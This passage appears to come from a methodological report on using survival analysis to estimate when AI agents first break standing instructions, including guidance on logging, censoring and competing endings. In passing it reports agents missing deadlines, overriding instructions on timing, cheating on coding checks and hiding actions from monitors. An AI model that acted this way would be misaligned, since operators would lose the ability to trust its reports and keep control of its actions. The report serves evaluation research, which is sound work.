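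Reminders can also seem to help when they don't. Alligon and colleagues recount a study in which Academy Award winners seemed to live almost four years longer than less successful actors. The winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that allowed for this found no significant difference. Similarly, if users send a reminder at step 100 only in runs that have followed the instruction so far, every reminded run has survived 100 steps by definition. Splitting each run at the reminder, as the table does, and counting the earlier steps as time without a reminder corrects for this.

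The harness can also reset the time since the rule was last stated, as when Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md after compaction.

### Agents that work for days or weeks

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on eight tasks that replay several weeks of real news, market data and social media posts. The agents act only occasionally. Depending on the harness, an agent sets its own sleep time, writes a small program that wakes it, or manages a list of scheduled jobs. The simulated clock advances only while the agent waits.

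In one run, an agent using a Claude Haiku model had to deliver a digest every day. It worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day, against the instructions in its system prompt. A step clock counts the three weeks as one step, because going to sleep takes a single tool call. If the task ran for 28 days with one digest due each day, the agent met seven deadlines and missed the eighth while it slept. That first violation happened between two steps, so only a clock that counts days or deadlines can date it.

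In another run, an agent with scheduled jobs decided on its own to wait for more comments before sending notifications, and so missed some. Jin and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common such lapses are. Their standard harness discarded the oldest history once the context passed 60,000 tokens but kept the instruction, so the lapses probably didn't happen because the agents lost the instruction.

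An agent can fail a duty while asleep, for example by missing a deadline, but it cannot break a ban on unauthorised deletions. Three weeks of sleep therefore shouldn't count as three weeks of following that ban. How the agent is woken also matters. On two tasks that required a web browser, agents that set their own sleep time sometimes skipped whole days, and waking them with scheduled jobs gave better results.

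Calendar time also passes between sessions, such as overnight, while the step count stays the same. A new session the next morning may reload the project's instruction file but not a rule that the user typed the day before.

### What to log at each step

A tester who records only the step number can't switch to another clock later. Recording the following fields makes it possible to use any of the clocks within a run, and most of them take little storage.

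| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Run, session, turn and step number | Counting from the start of the run or of the session |
| Start and end time, and what woke the agent | Separating work from sleep |
| Tokens in the input, total tokens so far, and any compaction | Both token clocks |
| The exact input to the model | Checking whether each rule was present |
| For each rule: whether it is in force, when it arrived and when anyone last stated it | Delayed entry and clock resets |
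| For each rule: opportunity (yes, no or unclear) and its kind | Hazard per opportunity |
| The tool call with its arguments and result, including blocked and failed attempts | Dating the attempt and the outcome separately |
| Requests for permission, the answers and what they cover | Deciding whether an action broke the rule |
| For each rule: violation (yes, no or unclear) | The event itself |

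The model, the harness version and an estimate of human time need recording only once per run. Deadlines need their own rows because they can pass without the agent taking a step.

Missing fields in a log are a bigger problem than missing events. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For instance, if a log omits approvals, nobody can use it to check whether the agent followed "ask before you delete anything" in any given case. They find that agent logs often omit approvals, retries and handoffs between agents. They also found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

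## Estimating the survival curve and the hazard

For each run and each rule, such a log gives the step at which observation stopped and whether it stopped because the agent first violated the rule or because the run ended. This is enough to estimate the survival curve.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate on 100 runs

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 jobs under the instruction "ask before you delete anything" and stops any run that reaches step 40. To keep the arithmetic short, the table groups the steps into blocks of ten, and every run that ends without a violation does so at the end of a block.

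| Steps | Runs at risk | First violations | Ended without a violation | Hazard for the block | Clean after the block | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 5.0% | 95.0% | 91–99% |
| 11–20 | 85 | 4 | 16 | 4.7% | 90.5% | 85–96% |
| 21–30 | 65 | 4 | 21 | 6.2% | 85.0% | 77–93% |
| 31–40 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10.0% | 76.5% | 66–87% |

The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1958. The tester works through the blocks in order:

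1. Count the runs at risk, which are those still going with no violation so far. The second block has 85.
2. Divide the first violations in the block by that number. This gives the hazard for the block, 4 / 85 or 4.7%.
3. Subtract the hazard from 1 and multiply by the share of runs that were clean after the previous block: 0.950 × 81/85 = 0.905.
4. Remove the runs that broke the rule and the runs that ended. The third block starts with 85 − 4 − 16 = 65.

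After four blocks, the estimate is

S(40) = 95/100 × 81/85 × 61/65 × 36/40 = 76.5%

The estimated risk of a violation within 40 steps is therefore 23.5%. Dividing the 17 observed violations by all 100 runs gives 17%, which is too low because it treats the 47 runs that ended before step 40 as if they would have had no violation by then. The Kaplan–Meier estimate includes those runs only for the steps they completed, which is valid if they were as likely to break the rule later as the runs that continued.

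The estimated curve looks like a staircase that drops at each violation. The drops get larger as runs leave, from 1 point per violation in the first block to about 2 points in the last. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), written for medical statisticians, explains that a long flat stretch above zero can mean that some patients will never have the event, especially if events were already becoming rarer. For agents, it could mean that some runs would never break the rule, but a flat stretch based on a handful of runs is weak evidence.

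In this report, S(t) is the probability that the event comes after step t. *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025) defines it as the probability that the event comes at time t or later. The two curves are one step apart, so comparing published figures requires checking which definition each one uses.

### How precise the estimate is

The usual standard error for a Kaplan–Meier curve comes from Greenwood's formula, where n is the number of runs at risk in each block and d the number of first violations:

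standard error of S(t) = S(t) × √( sum of d / (n × (n − d)) )

At step 40 the sum is 0.0049, so the standard error is 0.765 × 0.070, or 5.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 66% to 87%. More than half of the sum comes from the last block, which has only 40 runs at risk. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many runs.

The interval for the risk runs from 13% to 34%, which includes the 17% from simple counting. Simple counting still isn't a reasonable alternative, because it treats unfinished runs as clean. This can only lower the estimated risk, whereas chance can move an estimate in either direction.

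The hazard estimates are even less certain. The estimated hazard doubles from 5% in the first block to 10% in the last, but these data don't show that the risk rises, because the exact confidence interval for the last block (4 violations in 40 runs) is 3% to 24%.

Greenwood's formula works badly for rules that agents almost never break. With one violation in 100 runs, the upper limit for the share of clean runs is 101%. Statisticians avoid this by calculating the interval on the log(−log S) scale, which gives 64% to 85% at step 40 in the example. With no violations, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 100 complete runs without a violation are compatible with a risk of up to about 3% per run. At that risk, all 100 runs would be clean about 5% of the time (0.97^100).

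All these intervals also require the runs to be independent. If the tester runs each of ten tasks ten times, and one task makes the agent more likely to delete files against its instructions, the violations will cluster in that task's runs. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this. The tester draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculates the curve. After repeating this perhaps a thousand times, the tester uses the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which measured how long code written by agents remained unmodified, resampled whole repositories in this way.

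*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents' risk of breaking a policy within ten requests under two conditions. It warns that the bootstrap understates uncertainty when one condition has no violations, so it adds a permutation test. In such cases, the test's p-value is 2 / 2^m, where m is the number of clusters with a violation. Twenty violations spread over three clusters give a p-value of 0.25, while six violations in six clusters give 0.03. New tasks are therefore more useful than further repetitions of the same ones.

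### Regression on one row per step

The Kaplan–Meier estimate describes a group of runs. To estimate how a covariate x, such as the version of the harness, changes the hazard, a tester can fit a discrete-time hazard regression:

logit h(t) = α(t) + βx

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, h / (1 − h). The term α(t) sets the hazard at each step when x is zero, and β is the effect of x.

Standard logistic regression software can fit this model once the data have one row per run and step. A run with its first violation at step 23 has 22 rows marked 0, one marked 1, and none for later steps. A run that ends at step 20 without a violation has 20 rows marked 0. Each row also holds the value of x at that step, so x can change during a run, for example when the harness compacts the context.

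The rows can be treated separately even though many come from the same run. The probability that a run stays clean for 22 steps and then breaks the rule is the product of 22 factors of (1 − h) and one factor of h, and logistic regression multiplies the probabilities of separate rows in the same way. It does not account for similarities between runs on the same task, so the standard errors still need to be corrected for clustering by task.

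Dividing the 100 runs into blocks of ten steps gives 290 rows, 17 of which are marked 1. With a separate α for each block and no covariate, the regression returns the hazards in the table. Fitting a separate α for each of the 40 steps would fail because most steps have no violations. A tester with few violations can use blocks or let α follow a simple curve. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per coefficient, so 17 violations are too few for four blocks and a covariate.

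The exponential of β is the odds ratio. Suppose a new version of the harness has an odds ratio of 2. In the first block, the odds rise from 5/95 to 10/95, and the hazard rises from 5% to 9.5%. Doubling the odds in all four blocks raises the risk by step 40 from 23.5% to 40.4%. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the hazards when the hazards are small, but not when they are large. For example, doubling the odds raises a hazard of 50% only to 67%. Reports should therefore give the resulting survival curves along with the odds ratio.

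### The restricted mean

An operator may find it easier to use an average number of steps. The ordinary mean time to a violation is unavailable when many runs never have one, but a tester can calculate the mean up to a fixed limit, called the restricted mean survival time. It is the area under the survival curve:

restricted mean up to step L = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1)

S(0) is 1. If the violations in the example are spread evenly within each block, the restricted mean up to step 40 is about 36, meaning that runs would last about 36 steps on average before breaking the rule or reaching step 40.

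The choice of limit can change which agent has the higher restricted mean. The steady-risk and early-risk agents described earlier both have an 80% pass rate at 100 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, the steady-risk agent has the higher restricted mean, about 90 steps against 81, because its violations come later. With a limit of 400 steps, the early-risk agent is ahead, with 321 steps against 265. A restricted mean can't be interpreted without its limit, which should match the length of the job the operator has in mind.

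### When a Cox or Weibull model is worth using

The Cox model is the most common regression in medical survival analysis:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(βx)

In the Cox model, the baseline hazard h0(t) can have any shape, and the analyst can estimate β without specifying that shape. exp(β) is a hazard ratio. The model is useful when time is measured in nearly continuous units, such as seconds or tokens, because estimating a separate α for every value would be impossible. When time is counted in steps, many runs have their first violation at the same step. The Cox model needs adjustments to handle these ties, so the logistic version is simpler.

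The basic Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout. The basic logistic model makes a similar assumption about the odds ratio. If a reminder halves the hazard for 20 steps and then stops working, a single ratio won't be accurate for either period. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that the hazard ratio between agents' and humans' code changed over time, so it split the follow-up into periods and also gave restricted means at 90 and 150 days. Testers of agents can do the same, or add a term to the regression that lets β change with t.

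A Weibull model goes further and gives the whole curve a fixed shape:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ sets the time scale. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and stays constant if k equals 1. A Weibull model has only two numbers to estimate, so it can make good use of sparse data. It can also extend the curve beyond the longest test, but the extension depends heavily on the assumed shape. A Weibull curve drawn through the example's estimates at steps 10 and 40 has a k of about 1.2 and predicts that 25% of runs would still be clean at step 160. A constant-hazard curve through the estimate at step 40 predicts 34%. Both curves lie inside all four confidence intervals in the table, so we can't tell from the 100 runs which prediction is better. If an operator wants to know about step 160, the tester should do some runs of that length.

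In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li and colleagues compared these models on conversations in which a simulated user argued against a correct answer. The effect of an abrupt change between consecutive prompts varied over the conversation, contrary to the Cox assumption. The Weibull models predicted failures with an average squared error of 0.18, against 0.34 for the Cox models, but this comparison is hard to trust. A related model, the log-normal, had an error of 0.000 at the eighth and last round, and real forecasts are rarely that accurate. The Weibull and log-normal models used summaries of each whole conversation, including its total drift in meaning, which may contain information about how long the conversation lasted. A tester who wants to predict violations should use only information available before the step in question.

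### First violations and repeated violations

The methods described so far follow an agent only until its first violation, which suits a rule about deletions. For a rule about code comments, the total number of violations matters more, because someone has to fix each one.

Suppose an agent deletes files without asking at steps 12, 15 and 40 of a 60-step run. There are three ways to record this:

- The first-violation time is 12, and the analysis ignores the rest.
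- The recurrent-event count is 3 in 60 steps, or 5 per 100 steps.
- The gap times are 12, 3 and 25 steps, followed by 20 steps without a violation. The last gap is censored, because the run ended before the next violation.

To estimate the average number of violations per run, a tester divides the total number of violations in each block by the number of runs still going, including those that have already broken the rule, and adds the results. With 8 violations among 100 runs in the first block and 9 among 90 in the second, the estimate is 0.08 + 0.10, or 0.18 violations per run by step 20.

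Gap times show whether another violation tends to follow soon after the first. Short second gaps may mean that the first violation made the next one more likely. But only runs with a first violation have a second gap, so the gaps may be short only because those runs were more prone to violations from the start.

McMillan's sessions show why both kinds of analysis are useful. Compliance after the first omission was 55%, compared with about 62% across all functions in the three tasks that required many of them, so agents did not permanently stop following the rule after a first lapse. Part of the difference may come from the general decline in compliance later in sessions. A first-violation analysis would treat a session with one missing comment the same as a session with fifteen. McMillan's main regression avoided this by using every function and giving each session its own baseline.

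Repeated violations also tend to cluster, which makes simple standard errors too small. Pan and colleagues show this with the California road tests. They modelled each company's monthly exits from autonomous mode as a Poisson count, the usual model for independent events, with miles driven as the exposure. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But its counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson model, and correcting for that raised the standard error to 1.6 points, which made the decline indistinguishable from zero. Counts of an agent's violations need the same check, with opportunities in place of miles.

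### Waiting for a marshmallow

The largest application of these methods to agents is the wait-or-claim study by Bogdanov and colleagues, in which an agent could end the run by claiming one marshmallow instead of waiting for two. They estimated Kaplan–Meier curves for eight models and fitted the logistic regression above, with a separate α for each step. They report that 17.6% of agents claimed early, including 6.2% at the first step. They also count 14,025 early claims in 84,540 total runs, which is 16.6%, so the 17.6% is probably an average over experimental conditions with unequal numbers of runs.

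They also report a median time to claim of about 17 steps and a restricted mean of 16.47. That median cannot describe all runs, because 82.4% of agents never claimed. The survival curve therefore never drops to 50%, and the true median lies beyond the end of the test.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe the 17 steps as the median among agents that claimed, but this doesn't fit their restricted mean. The steps are numbered 0 to 19. With a limit of 19, agents that never claimed contribute 0.824 × 19, or about 15.7 steps, to the mean. If half of the others had lasted at least 17 steps, they would add at least 1.5 more, for a total of about 17.2. The reported mean of 16.47 leaves only about 0.8 steps for all the agents that claimed, which puts their average claim at about step 4 or 5. A limit of 20 doesn't fit either, because the agents that never claimed would then contribute slightly more than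 16.47 by themselves.

The unrounded median, 16.98, suggests an explanation. A median of whole numbers of steps is either a whole number or halfway between two, so 16.98 must be an average of several medians. The appendix describes similar figures as means across experimental conditions. If the calculation assigned a time of 19 to agents that never claimed, most conditions would have a median of 19, and a few with many early claims would pull the average down to 17. Whatever the exact calculation, a reader who took 17 steps as the typical time of failure would expect failures late in a run, but many came at the start.

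The character an agent had to play had a large effect in the regression. At each step, agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of claiming that agents playing an adult had. An earlier study by the same team, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 19,200 times and found an odds ratio of 66.3. With that ratio, if an adult's hazard were 10%, a child's would be 88%, which is about 9 times the risk, not 66. Odds ratios from one model may not apply to another. Agents that couldn't see what others chose, for example, had 22% lower odds of claiming in the single-model study, but there was no detectable difference across the eight models.

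This event is very different from breaking a standing instruction, because an agent told to play a child who craves sweets is arguably following its instructions when it claims. But the study shows that testers can use standard methods to estimate hazards from tens of thousands of agent runs.

### Wrong answers and unsafe replies

The event in *Time-To-Inconsistency* is somewhat closer, because the model has to hold a position under pressure. The data cover 36,951 turns, with up to eight challenges in each conversation. However, the models had no tools and no instruction to keep to their answers, so the results are mainly relevant to what may happen when a user argues against a rule.

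Li and colleagues also turned a survival curve into a warning system. If a conversation has no error by turn t, the estimated risk of one within the next two turns is

1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

In a test on 140 conversations, the system warned of the error in 76% of the 88 conversations that went wrong, typically two turns ahead. It also gave warnings in 19% of the 52 conversations that did not go wrong. The same formula would let a harness request human review when an agent's risk of a violation passes a limit, but Li and colleagues tested it only on finished conversations, using the Weibull model, whose accuracy is in doubt.

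In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models to resist users who work towards a harmful request in stages, in conversations of up to ten turns. A conversation counted as failed at the first reply that a model judge scored below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. 4% of conversations survived ten turns before the training and 71% after it.

That cut-off counts some safe replies as failures, because the judge's instructions give a bare refusal a score of 0 and reserve negative scores for harmful replies. When only negative scores counted as failures, survival to turn ten was 9% before training and 80% after. With a cut-off of 3, which requires an ideal reply every time, survival was 2% before training and 42% after. Training improved survival under every definition of failure, but the level of risk depended heavily on the definition.

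In the study's data, simple counting and the Kaplan–Meier estimate also give different results. For the smaller untrained model, 18% of conversations contained no unsafe reply, but estimated survival to turn eight was 6%. The test conversations averaged 6.3 turns, so many ended before turn eight. The two figures may also use slightly different definitions of an unsafe reply, which could explain part of the difference.

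The event in Hu and colleagues' study resembles breaking a prohibition under pressure from a user. But the prohibition came from training and the judge's scoring guide, not from a rule given to the model for that session, and the models did not use tools.

### The missing study of standing instructions

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a hazard model to first violations of a standing instruction by agents doing ordinary work. McMillan came closest by plotting the share of Claude Code sessions still fully compliant after each function, much like a Kaplan–Meier curve, but he did not fit a regression to the first omissions.

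His figures show what such an analysis could add. In the main set of 1,150 sessions with the rule, 756 (66%) had at least one omission. But 460 of the 1,150 were for two small tasks that usually needed only one function, and the compliance rates for these tasks imply that at most 82 of those sessions had an omission. So at least 674 (98%) of the 690 longer sessions, which involved many functions, had one. Neither the overall 66% nor the average compliance of 62% in the longer tasks makes this clear.

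*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* also measures broken rules, but the risk it reports over ten requests gives only one point on a survival curve.

Existing tests are unlikely to fill the gap. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026. None reported everything needed to estimate, attempt by attempt, the chances that an agent would finish the task, stop safely or go beyond its permitted scope. Seventy-nine counted a run as a failure if it used up its budget, so a reader can't tell which agents did something wrong and which only ran out of budget.

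## Handling runs that end before any violation

Of the 100 runs in the example, 17 contained a violation, 36 reached the 40-step limit without one, and 47 ended earlier without one. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 23.5% relies on an assumption about those 47 runs, and how reasonable that assumption is depends on why they ended.

### Why runs end

Censoring occurs when observation stops before a violation, so nobody knows when or whether one would have occurred. Censoring is administrative if the tester fixed the stopping point in advance. It is informative if the runs that stop early are more or less likely to have a violation than similar runs that continue. A competing event is an ending after which a violation can no longer occur.

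| How a clean run ends | Usual category | When the category changes |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a step limit set in advance | Administrative censoring | A limit on tokens or cost can be informative, because a struggling agent may reach it in fewer steps |
| The agent finishes the task | Competing event | Censoring, if the operator wants to know about longer tasks |
| The software crashes | Censoring | Informative, if crashes are more common when the agent is in difficulty |
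| The user stops it | Informative censoring | Competing event, if users will stop runs in the same way in real use |
| The agent stops and asks | Competing event | Not an ending at all, if somebody answers and the run continues |
| A monitor halts it | Competing event | Informative censoring, if the monitor is only there for the test |

Whether an ending counts as censoring or as a competing event depends on the question, as Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) explain in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*. One of their examples is infection during a hospital stay. A patient who goes home can no longer catch an infection on the ward, so discharge is a competing event if the question is how many patients catch one. If the question is how many would catch one if everybody stayed, discharge is censoring. Young and colleagues consider the second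 question unrealistic, because no hospital would keep every recovered patient. The equivalent question makes more sense for agents, because an operator can give an agent a longer task.

Censoring is unusually simple in the marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues. An agent could end a run early only by claiming the reward, and every other run continued to the last step. All censoring was therefore administrative, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of agents that claimed by the end of the test equals the observed share.

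In ordinary use, early endings are unlikely to be random. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9% of turns, and new users in about 5%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Runs that users stop for these reasons may well be more likely than others to lead to a violation if continued. But in 7% of interruptions, users had received enough help to continue by themselves, which doesn't suggest a higher risk. Interruptions were also more common on complex tasks. Claude assigned the reasons, and an interrupted turn does not always end the session, so these figures don't support a stronger conclusion than that early endings are unlikely to be random.

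Claude Code also stops by itself, and 11% of those stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Under the rule "ask before you delete anything", such a stop is what the user wanted. But if a test has nobody to answer, every run ends at the first deletion, either with a question or with a violation, so the test can't measure whether the agent would still ask at its tenth deletion. A simulated user who answers requests for permission solves this problem.

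Logs can also misrepresent how an agent tried to end a run. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. A log with only the final outcome would make the agent look as if it had refused to stop, so a tester should record each attempt to stop and whether the harness carried it out.

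A monitor that halts runs shortly before a violation removes the riskiest ones, and assuming those runs were no riskier than the others makes the estimated risk too low. A monitor that only observes does not end any runs, but Bouke points out that if the log depends on what the monitor detects, it will miss violations by an agent that hides its actions.

### Why both 17% and 23.5% can be right

The Kaplan–Meier estimate effectively assumes that about 6.5 of the 47 runs that ended early would have broken the rule by step 40 if they had continued. Adding these to the 17 observed violations gives 23.5 per 100 runs. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes this kind of estimate as the probability of an event in an ideal world where the other events do not exist.

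If the 47 runs ended because the agent had finished its task, the plain count of 17% correctly answers a different question, which is how many runs contain a violation before they end. The general formula for this share is the cumulative incidence. Let h(t) be the hazard of a first violation, as before, and c(t) the probability that a run still going at step t ends there with a competing event. The share of runs with a violation by step K is

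F(K) = sum over t from 1 to K of h(t) × [1 − h(1) − c(1)] × … × [1 − h(t − 1) − c(t − 1)]

The product in brackets is the share of runs still going just before step t. In the example, all 100 runs start the first block, and 5% break the rule in it. Of the 85 runs that start the second block, 4 break the rule, which adds 4 percentage points. The third and fourth blocks add 4 points each, for a total of 17%.

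When some runs are censored and others end in competing events, the result lies between the two figures if the censored runs were no different from the rest. Suppose that 12 of the 47 runs crashed for unrelated reasons and the other 35 finished their tasks. Of the crashes, 2 came at the end of the first block, 4 at the end of the second and 6 at the end of the third. The usual method is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which at each point multiplies the share of runs still going by the hazard of a violation, as *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* sets out. In this example, it gives a cumulative incidence of 18.4%.

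Statistical software may also report a subdistribution hazard, which keeps runs that finished without a violation in the denominator. In the last block of the original example, 4 of the 40 runs still going broke the rule, so the ordinary hazard is 10%. Before that block, 87 of the 100 runs had no violation, so the subdistribution hazard is 4 / 87, or 4.6%. The subdistribution hazard is useful for calculating the share of all runs that broke the rule (17%), but it understates the risk that an agent still working will break it.

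| Question | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| How many of the next 100 jobs of this kind will contain a violation, with the same 40-step limit? | 17 |
| What is the risk in a job that needs all 40 steps? | 23.5%, if the early enders were no different from the rest |
| How high could that risk be among these 100 runs if the early enders were different? | Up to 64% |

The 17% holds only if jobs in real use end for the same reasons and at the same rate as in the test. It also depends on the 40-step limit, because 36 runs were still going at that point and some might have broken the rule later. The 23.5% could be off because agents that finished early may have had short, easy tasks, and their first ten steps may be a poor guide to those of a long task.

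Cumulative incidence can also be low because runs end before a violation can happen. A harness that crashed at step 5 of every run would produce very few violations. Young and colleagues discuss the same problem in a trial of estrogen for prostate cancer. Of 125 patients on a high dose, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 of the 127 patients on placebo. Some of the apparent protection against prostate cancer death could therefore come from patients dying of something else first. Young and colleagues recommend reporting the effect on both kinds of death. For agents, this means reporting the share of runs that ended in each way alongside the share with a violation.

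### Bouke's model of competing endings

Bouke applies this approach to agents that make repeated attempts at a task. Each attempt can end the run with an approved completion, a safe stop or an action outside the agent's permitted scope, and otherwise the agent tries again until its budget runs out. (He also splits the hazard of such an action into the chance that the agent attempts it and the chance that the attempt succeeds.) If h and c are the same at every attempt, the formula simplifies to

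F(K) = h / (h + c) × [1 − (1 − h − c)^K]

Suppose that violation and completion each have a hazard of 1% per attempt. After ten attempts, the agent has a 9.1% chance of having violated the rule, which Bouke gives as 9.2%. With hazards of 10% each, the chance is 44.6%. In both cases, half of all runs would end in a violation if the budget were unlimited, so the ratio of the two hazards is a poor predictor of the risk within ten attempts. The choice of method matters more when runs end quickly. Treating completions as censoring would give 9.6% instead of 9.1% with hazards of 1%, and 65% instead of 44.6% with hazards of 10%.

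The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the risk of a violation below a chosen level. If the completion and violation hazards are both 1% per attempt, an operator who accepts a 5% risk can allow five attempts. If the completion hazard were 20% and the violation hazard still 1%, only 1 in 21 runs would ever end in a violation, so no budget would push the risk above 5%. These calculations assume that the hazards stay constant and don't depend on the budget. That assumption may fail, because an agent told it has two attempts left may behave differently from one told it has fifty.

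Safe stopping is especially important when the agent can't complete the task within its rules. If it never stops and the violation hazard stays at 1%, it will eventually break a rule. Adding a stopping hazard of 4% would reduce the share of runs that end in a violation to 20%. Bouke cites a test with coding tasks whose checks contradicted their instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, but in only 9% when it could refer the task to a human. Bouke notes that this option may have ended runs before the model cheated, or it may have made the model less inclined to try.

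Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, 87 recorded actions outside the permitted scope or breaches of the task's specification, 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. Seventy-nine did not separate running out of budget from failure, but that count includes papers that never mention the distinction. Ninety did not say whether the agent knew its budget, so their results may not apply to a different budget.

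These counts are approximate. When a second person independently coded 30 of the evaluations, the two coders agreed on only about three-quarters of the answers to questions such as whether an evaluation separated exhaustion from failure. Depending on how the unclear cases are resolved, the count of 20 could be anywhere from 19 to 27, and the count of 79 could be as high as 90.

### Correcting for selective endings with weights

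McMillan's study includes a clear case of selective observation. In 38 of 150 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a clarifying question and wrote no code. A real user could have answered, but the harness sent only one prompt, so these trials ended there. Thirty-six of them came from two of the five tasks, adding a sign-in system and reorganising a sidebar. Among Sonnet 4.6's trials, the sidebar task also had the lowest compliance, 45%.

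Opus 4.7 wrote the required comment in about 82% of functions, but McMillan notes that this figure covers only the trials that produced code. Comparing it with the figure for Sonnet 4.6, which produced code in every trial, would be unfair because the task with the lowest compliance is under-represented among Opus's trials with code. Opus also produced code more often with the instruction file (82 of 100 trials) than without it (30 of 50).

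Inverse-probability weighting can correct for this kind of selection. Each run that continues counts for itself and for similar runs that ended. Its weight is 1 divided by the estimated probability that a run with its recorded history would still be under observation.

Suppose 50 of the 100 runs in the example were cleanup tasks, 50 were report-writing tasks, and users stopped many of the cleanup runs early.

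| Steps | Cleanup runs at risk | Cleanup violations | Report runs at risk | Report violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50 | 4 | 50 | 1 |
| 11–20 | 38 | 3 | 47 | 1 |
| 21–30 | 22 | 3 | 43 | 1 |
| 31–40 | 7 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

The totals match the original data. But by the last block, cleanup runs make up only 7 of the 40 runs at risk, although they were half of the original sample and much more prone to violations. A cleanup run without a violation had about a 19% chance of not being stopped early before that point, so each of the seven gets a weight of 5.2, while each of the 33 report runs gets 1.4. Weighting raises the block's hazard from 10% to 16% and the estimated risk by step 40 from 23.5% to about 30%. About a third of that 30% comes from two violations among seven cleanup runs, so the estimate is very imprecise.

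Young and colleagues set out three conditions for weighting:

- Among runs with the same recorded history, those that end must have the same future risk as those that continue. If users stop a run because of something the log doesn't record, weighting cannot correct for it.
- Every kind of run must have some chance of continuing. If users had stopped all the cleanup runs by step 30, no weight could replace them.
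- It must be clear what continuing would have meant. "The user does not interrupt" is clear enough, but "the agent carries on after finishing" is not, unless the tester specifies the next task.

The model that predicts early endings must also be accurate. It should use information that changes during the run, such as recent errors and context size, because the kind of task alone will rarely explain why a user intervened. Data from the same test cannot confirm that runs that ended early had the same future risk of a violation as runs that continued. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* makes the same point about the assumption that a patient's different risks are independent.

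### Bounds that need fewer assumptions

A tester can instead calculate the lowest and highest risk that the unknown outcomes allow. The risk of a violation by step 40 is 17% if none of the 47 runs that ended early would have broken the rule by then, and (17 + 47) / 100, or 64%, if all of them would have. These bounds require no assumption about why the runs ended, but they do not include sampling error, so the range for future runs is wider.

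A range from 17% to 64% is too wide for many decisions. The tester can narrow it by assuming a limit on how much the runs that ended early might have differed from those that continued. The table applies a multiple of the continuing runs' hazards to each of the 47 runs that ended early, starting from the point where it ended.

| Hazard of early enders compared with continuing runs | Risk by step 40 |
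|---|---|
| Zero | 17% |
| Half | 20% |
| Equal | 23.5% |
| Double | 30% |
| Triple | 35% |
| All 47 break the rule | 64% |

If an operator would add a software check only for a risk above 35%, the runs that ended early would change the decision only if they were more than three times as likely to break the rule as the other runs. Someone who knows why the runs ended can judge whether that is plausible. If the operator's limit is 25%, even a small difference would change the decision, so the test needs fewer early endings.

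The same approach works for McMillan's missing trials. With the instruction file present, 18 of the 100 Opus 4.7 trials produced no code, and the other 82 produced 814 functions in total. If each missing trial had added 17 functions, close to Sonnet 4.6's average on the two tasks involved, overall compliance would be between about 59% and 87%.

Weighted estimates and bounds rest on different assumptions, so it helps to report them separately. The statistical software described in *coherent4cast* (Adetunji and Adetunji, 2026) does this. It also distinguishes periods without events from periods in which nobody recorded events. Similarly, a gap in an agent's log should not count as steps without a violation.

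### Runs checked only at certain points

Some tests don't observe every step. If a tester compares a folder with a backup after every ten steps, and a file is present at step 10 but missing at step 20, the deletion happened in steps 11 to 20. Such data are interval censored. *Regression models for interval censored data using parametric pseudo-observations* notes the standard assumption that check times are independent of the risk. This assumption fails if the tester checks whenever something looks suspicious. A check can also miss a violation, for example if the agent restores the file before step 20.

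Current-status data include only one check per run. *Wasserstein GAN-based estimation for conditional distribution function with current status data* gives the example of a survey that tested blood samples for signs of a past virus infection. A positive sample shows that the infection came before the test, but not when.

Dating each violation at the check that found it can bias the results. Suppose the true risk of a violation is 10% by step 20 and 20% by step 40. A tester checks 50 runs once at step 20 and finds 5 violations, and checks another 50 once at step 40 and finds 10. These shares match the true risks, but a Kaplan–Meier estimate that uses the check times as violation times gives 1 − (95/100 × 40/50), or 24%, by step 40. This is too high because some violations found at step 40 happened before step 20, when all 100 runs were at risk. *Estimation of Recurrence of Colorectal Adenomas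 with Dependent Censoring* reports the same upward bias when doctors date the return of growths in the bowel by the examination that found them.

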